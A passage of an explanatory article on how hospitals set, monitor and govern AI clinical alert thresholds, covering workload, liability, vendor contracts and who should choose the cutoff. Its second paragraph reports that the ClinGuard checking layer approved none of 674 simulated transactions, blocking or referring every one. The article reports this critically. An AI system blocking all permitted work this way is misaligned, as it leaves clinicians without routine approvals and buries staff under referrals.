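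For monitoring, Wu and colleagues use a cumulative sum, which adds up departures from the normal level over time. One unusual day has little effect, but a small change that persists eventually triggers a review. This would suit an alert whose daily count varies a lot.

The evidence for ClinGuard comes from laboratory tests that did not cover this procedure. In one set of 674 simulated transactions, the checking layer approved none, blocking each one or passing it to a person. This was partly because documents were missing from the test data, but a checker that refers everything to staff would create the burden the procedure is meant to control. The team plans a trial at Duke in which hospital units switch to the system at randomly assigned times.

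The procedure also takes a lot of staff time. If two clinicians each review 300 charts and spend 15 minutes on each chart, one change takes 150 hours. A hospital that changed each of 20 AI alerts once a year would need 3,000 hours, close to two full-time posts. It would probably have to reserve the full procedure for alerts about serious harm and use smaller samples for the rest.

### Liability

Every usable threshold misses some patients. Some hospitals may hesitate to document a threshold because the record would show that a committee expected the alert to miss, say, 40 patients a year. But after a death, a hospital with no record would have to explain why nobody had estimated how many patients the alert would miss. A written comparison of the options is probably easier to defend, though this depends on national law and the facts of the case.

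Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a vendor built the model, a committee set the threshold and a doctor dismissed the alert. In its fourth criterion, the FDA assumes that professionals will rely on their own judgment. This could leave a doctor answering for one dismissed warning among hundreds, despite having no say in how many the system sent. Hospital policy can require investigators of any such incident to examine the threshold and the alert burden as well as the doctor's decision to dismiss the alert, though it can't determine what a court will decide. It can also make clear to staff that the absence of an alert does not mean a patient is safe.

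The contract should state who is responsible if the software fails to send an alert, if the vendor changes the model without notice, or if the hospital picks a threshold outside the supported range. National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws now that the certification duties are being removed.

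### Who should have the final say

Local clinicians have a strong claim to choose the threshold because the right score depends on their staff and patients, as shown by its range of 14 to 37 across four health systems. A vendor also can't know that one physician assistant covers 200 patients at night, or that a ward has just lost three nurses.

But local control helps only if someone measures the results. In the 16-hospital system with shared software and rules, Leapfrog scores ranged from 26% to 89%. Differences between patients are unlikely to justify such a wide gap. Some of those hospitals had probably switched off warnings that their patients needed, or had never switched them on.

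Central settings would limit this variation and help hospitals that have no analysts. A small hospital with 20 serious events a year cannot learn much from its own data. If its alert catches 12 of the 20, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Wu and colleagues propose a shared registry from which smaller institutions could adopt existing policies instead of writing their own. Other hospitals could also inspect and challenge those policies.

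However, a shared score would mean different risks in different hospitals. A central body could instead set the definition of a real case, the acceptable range of false alerts per case and the audit method. A regional analyst could then convert the false-alert ratio into a score for each hospital, pooling data from similar hospitals where numbers are small. Local clinicians would choose within the range and check that their staff could handle the alerts. This resembles ClinGuard's permitted ranges and keeps most of the benefits of both approaches.

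Vendors are less suitable as the central authority. They can compare results across many customers, and their recommended threshold is a reasonable starting point for a silent trial. But they have a product to sell and do not pay for the nurses' time, so the hospital needs to check their recommendation locally before launch.

Patients have a different kind of claim to a say in how alerts are set, because they suffer most from missed cases, but hospitals seldom ask them. ClinGuard's six steps don't include patients, and CHAI recommends interviewing "clinicians or relevant end-users" about whether a sepsis model is accurate, trustworthy and easy to fit into their work.

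A patient panel can say which errors matter most to it, but there are good reasons not to let it pick the score that triggers an alert. Patients might ask for more alerts than staff can handle. Participants in the bowel screening experiment accepted 2,250 false positives for each case of cancer, and that rate of false sepsis alerts would overwhelm a ward's nurses. The patients on a panel also can't speak for everyone who will pass through the hospital.

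The invented hospital could show a panel both options: 80 missed cases and 380 false alerts a year at the current threshold, or 40 missed cases and 840 false alerts at the lower one. It should also explain that false alerts can harm patients. The committee would still decide, but it would have to record why if it went against the panel's preference.
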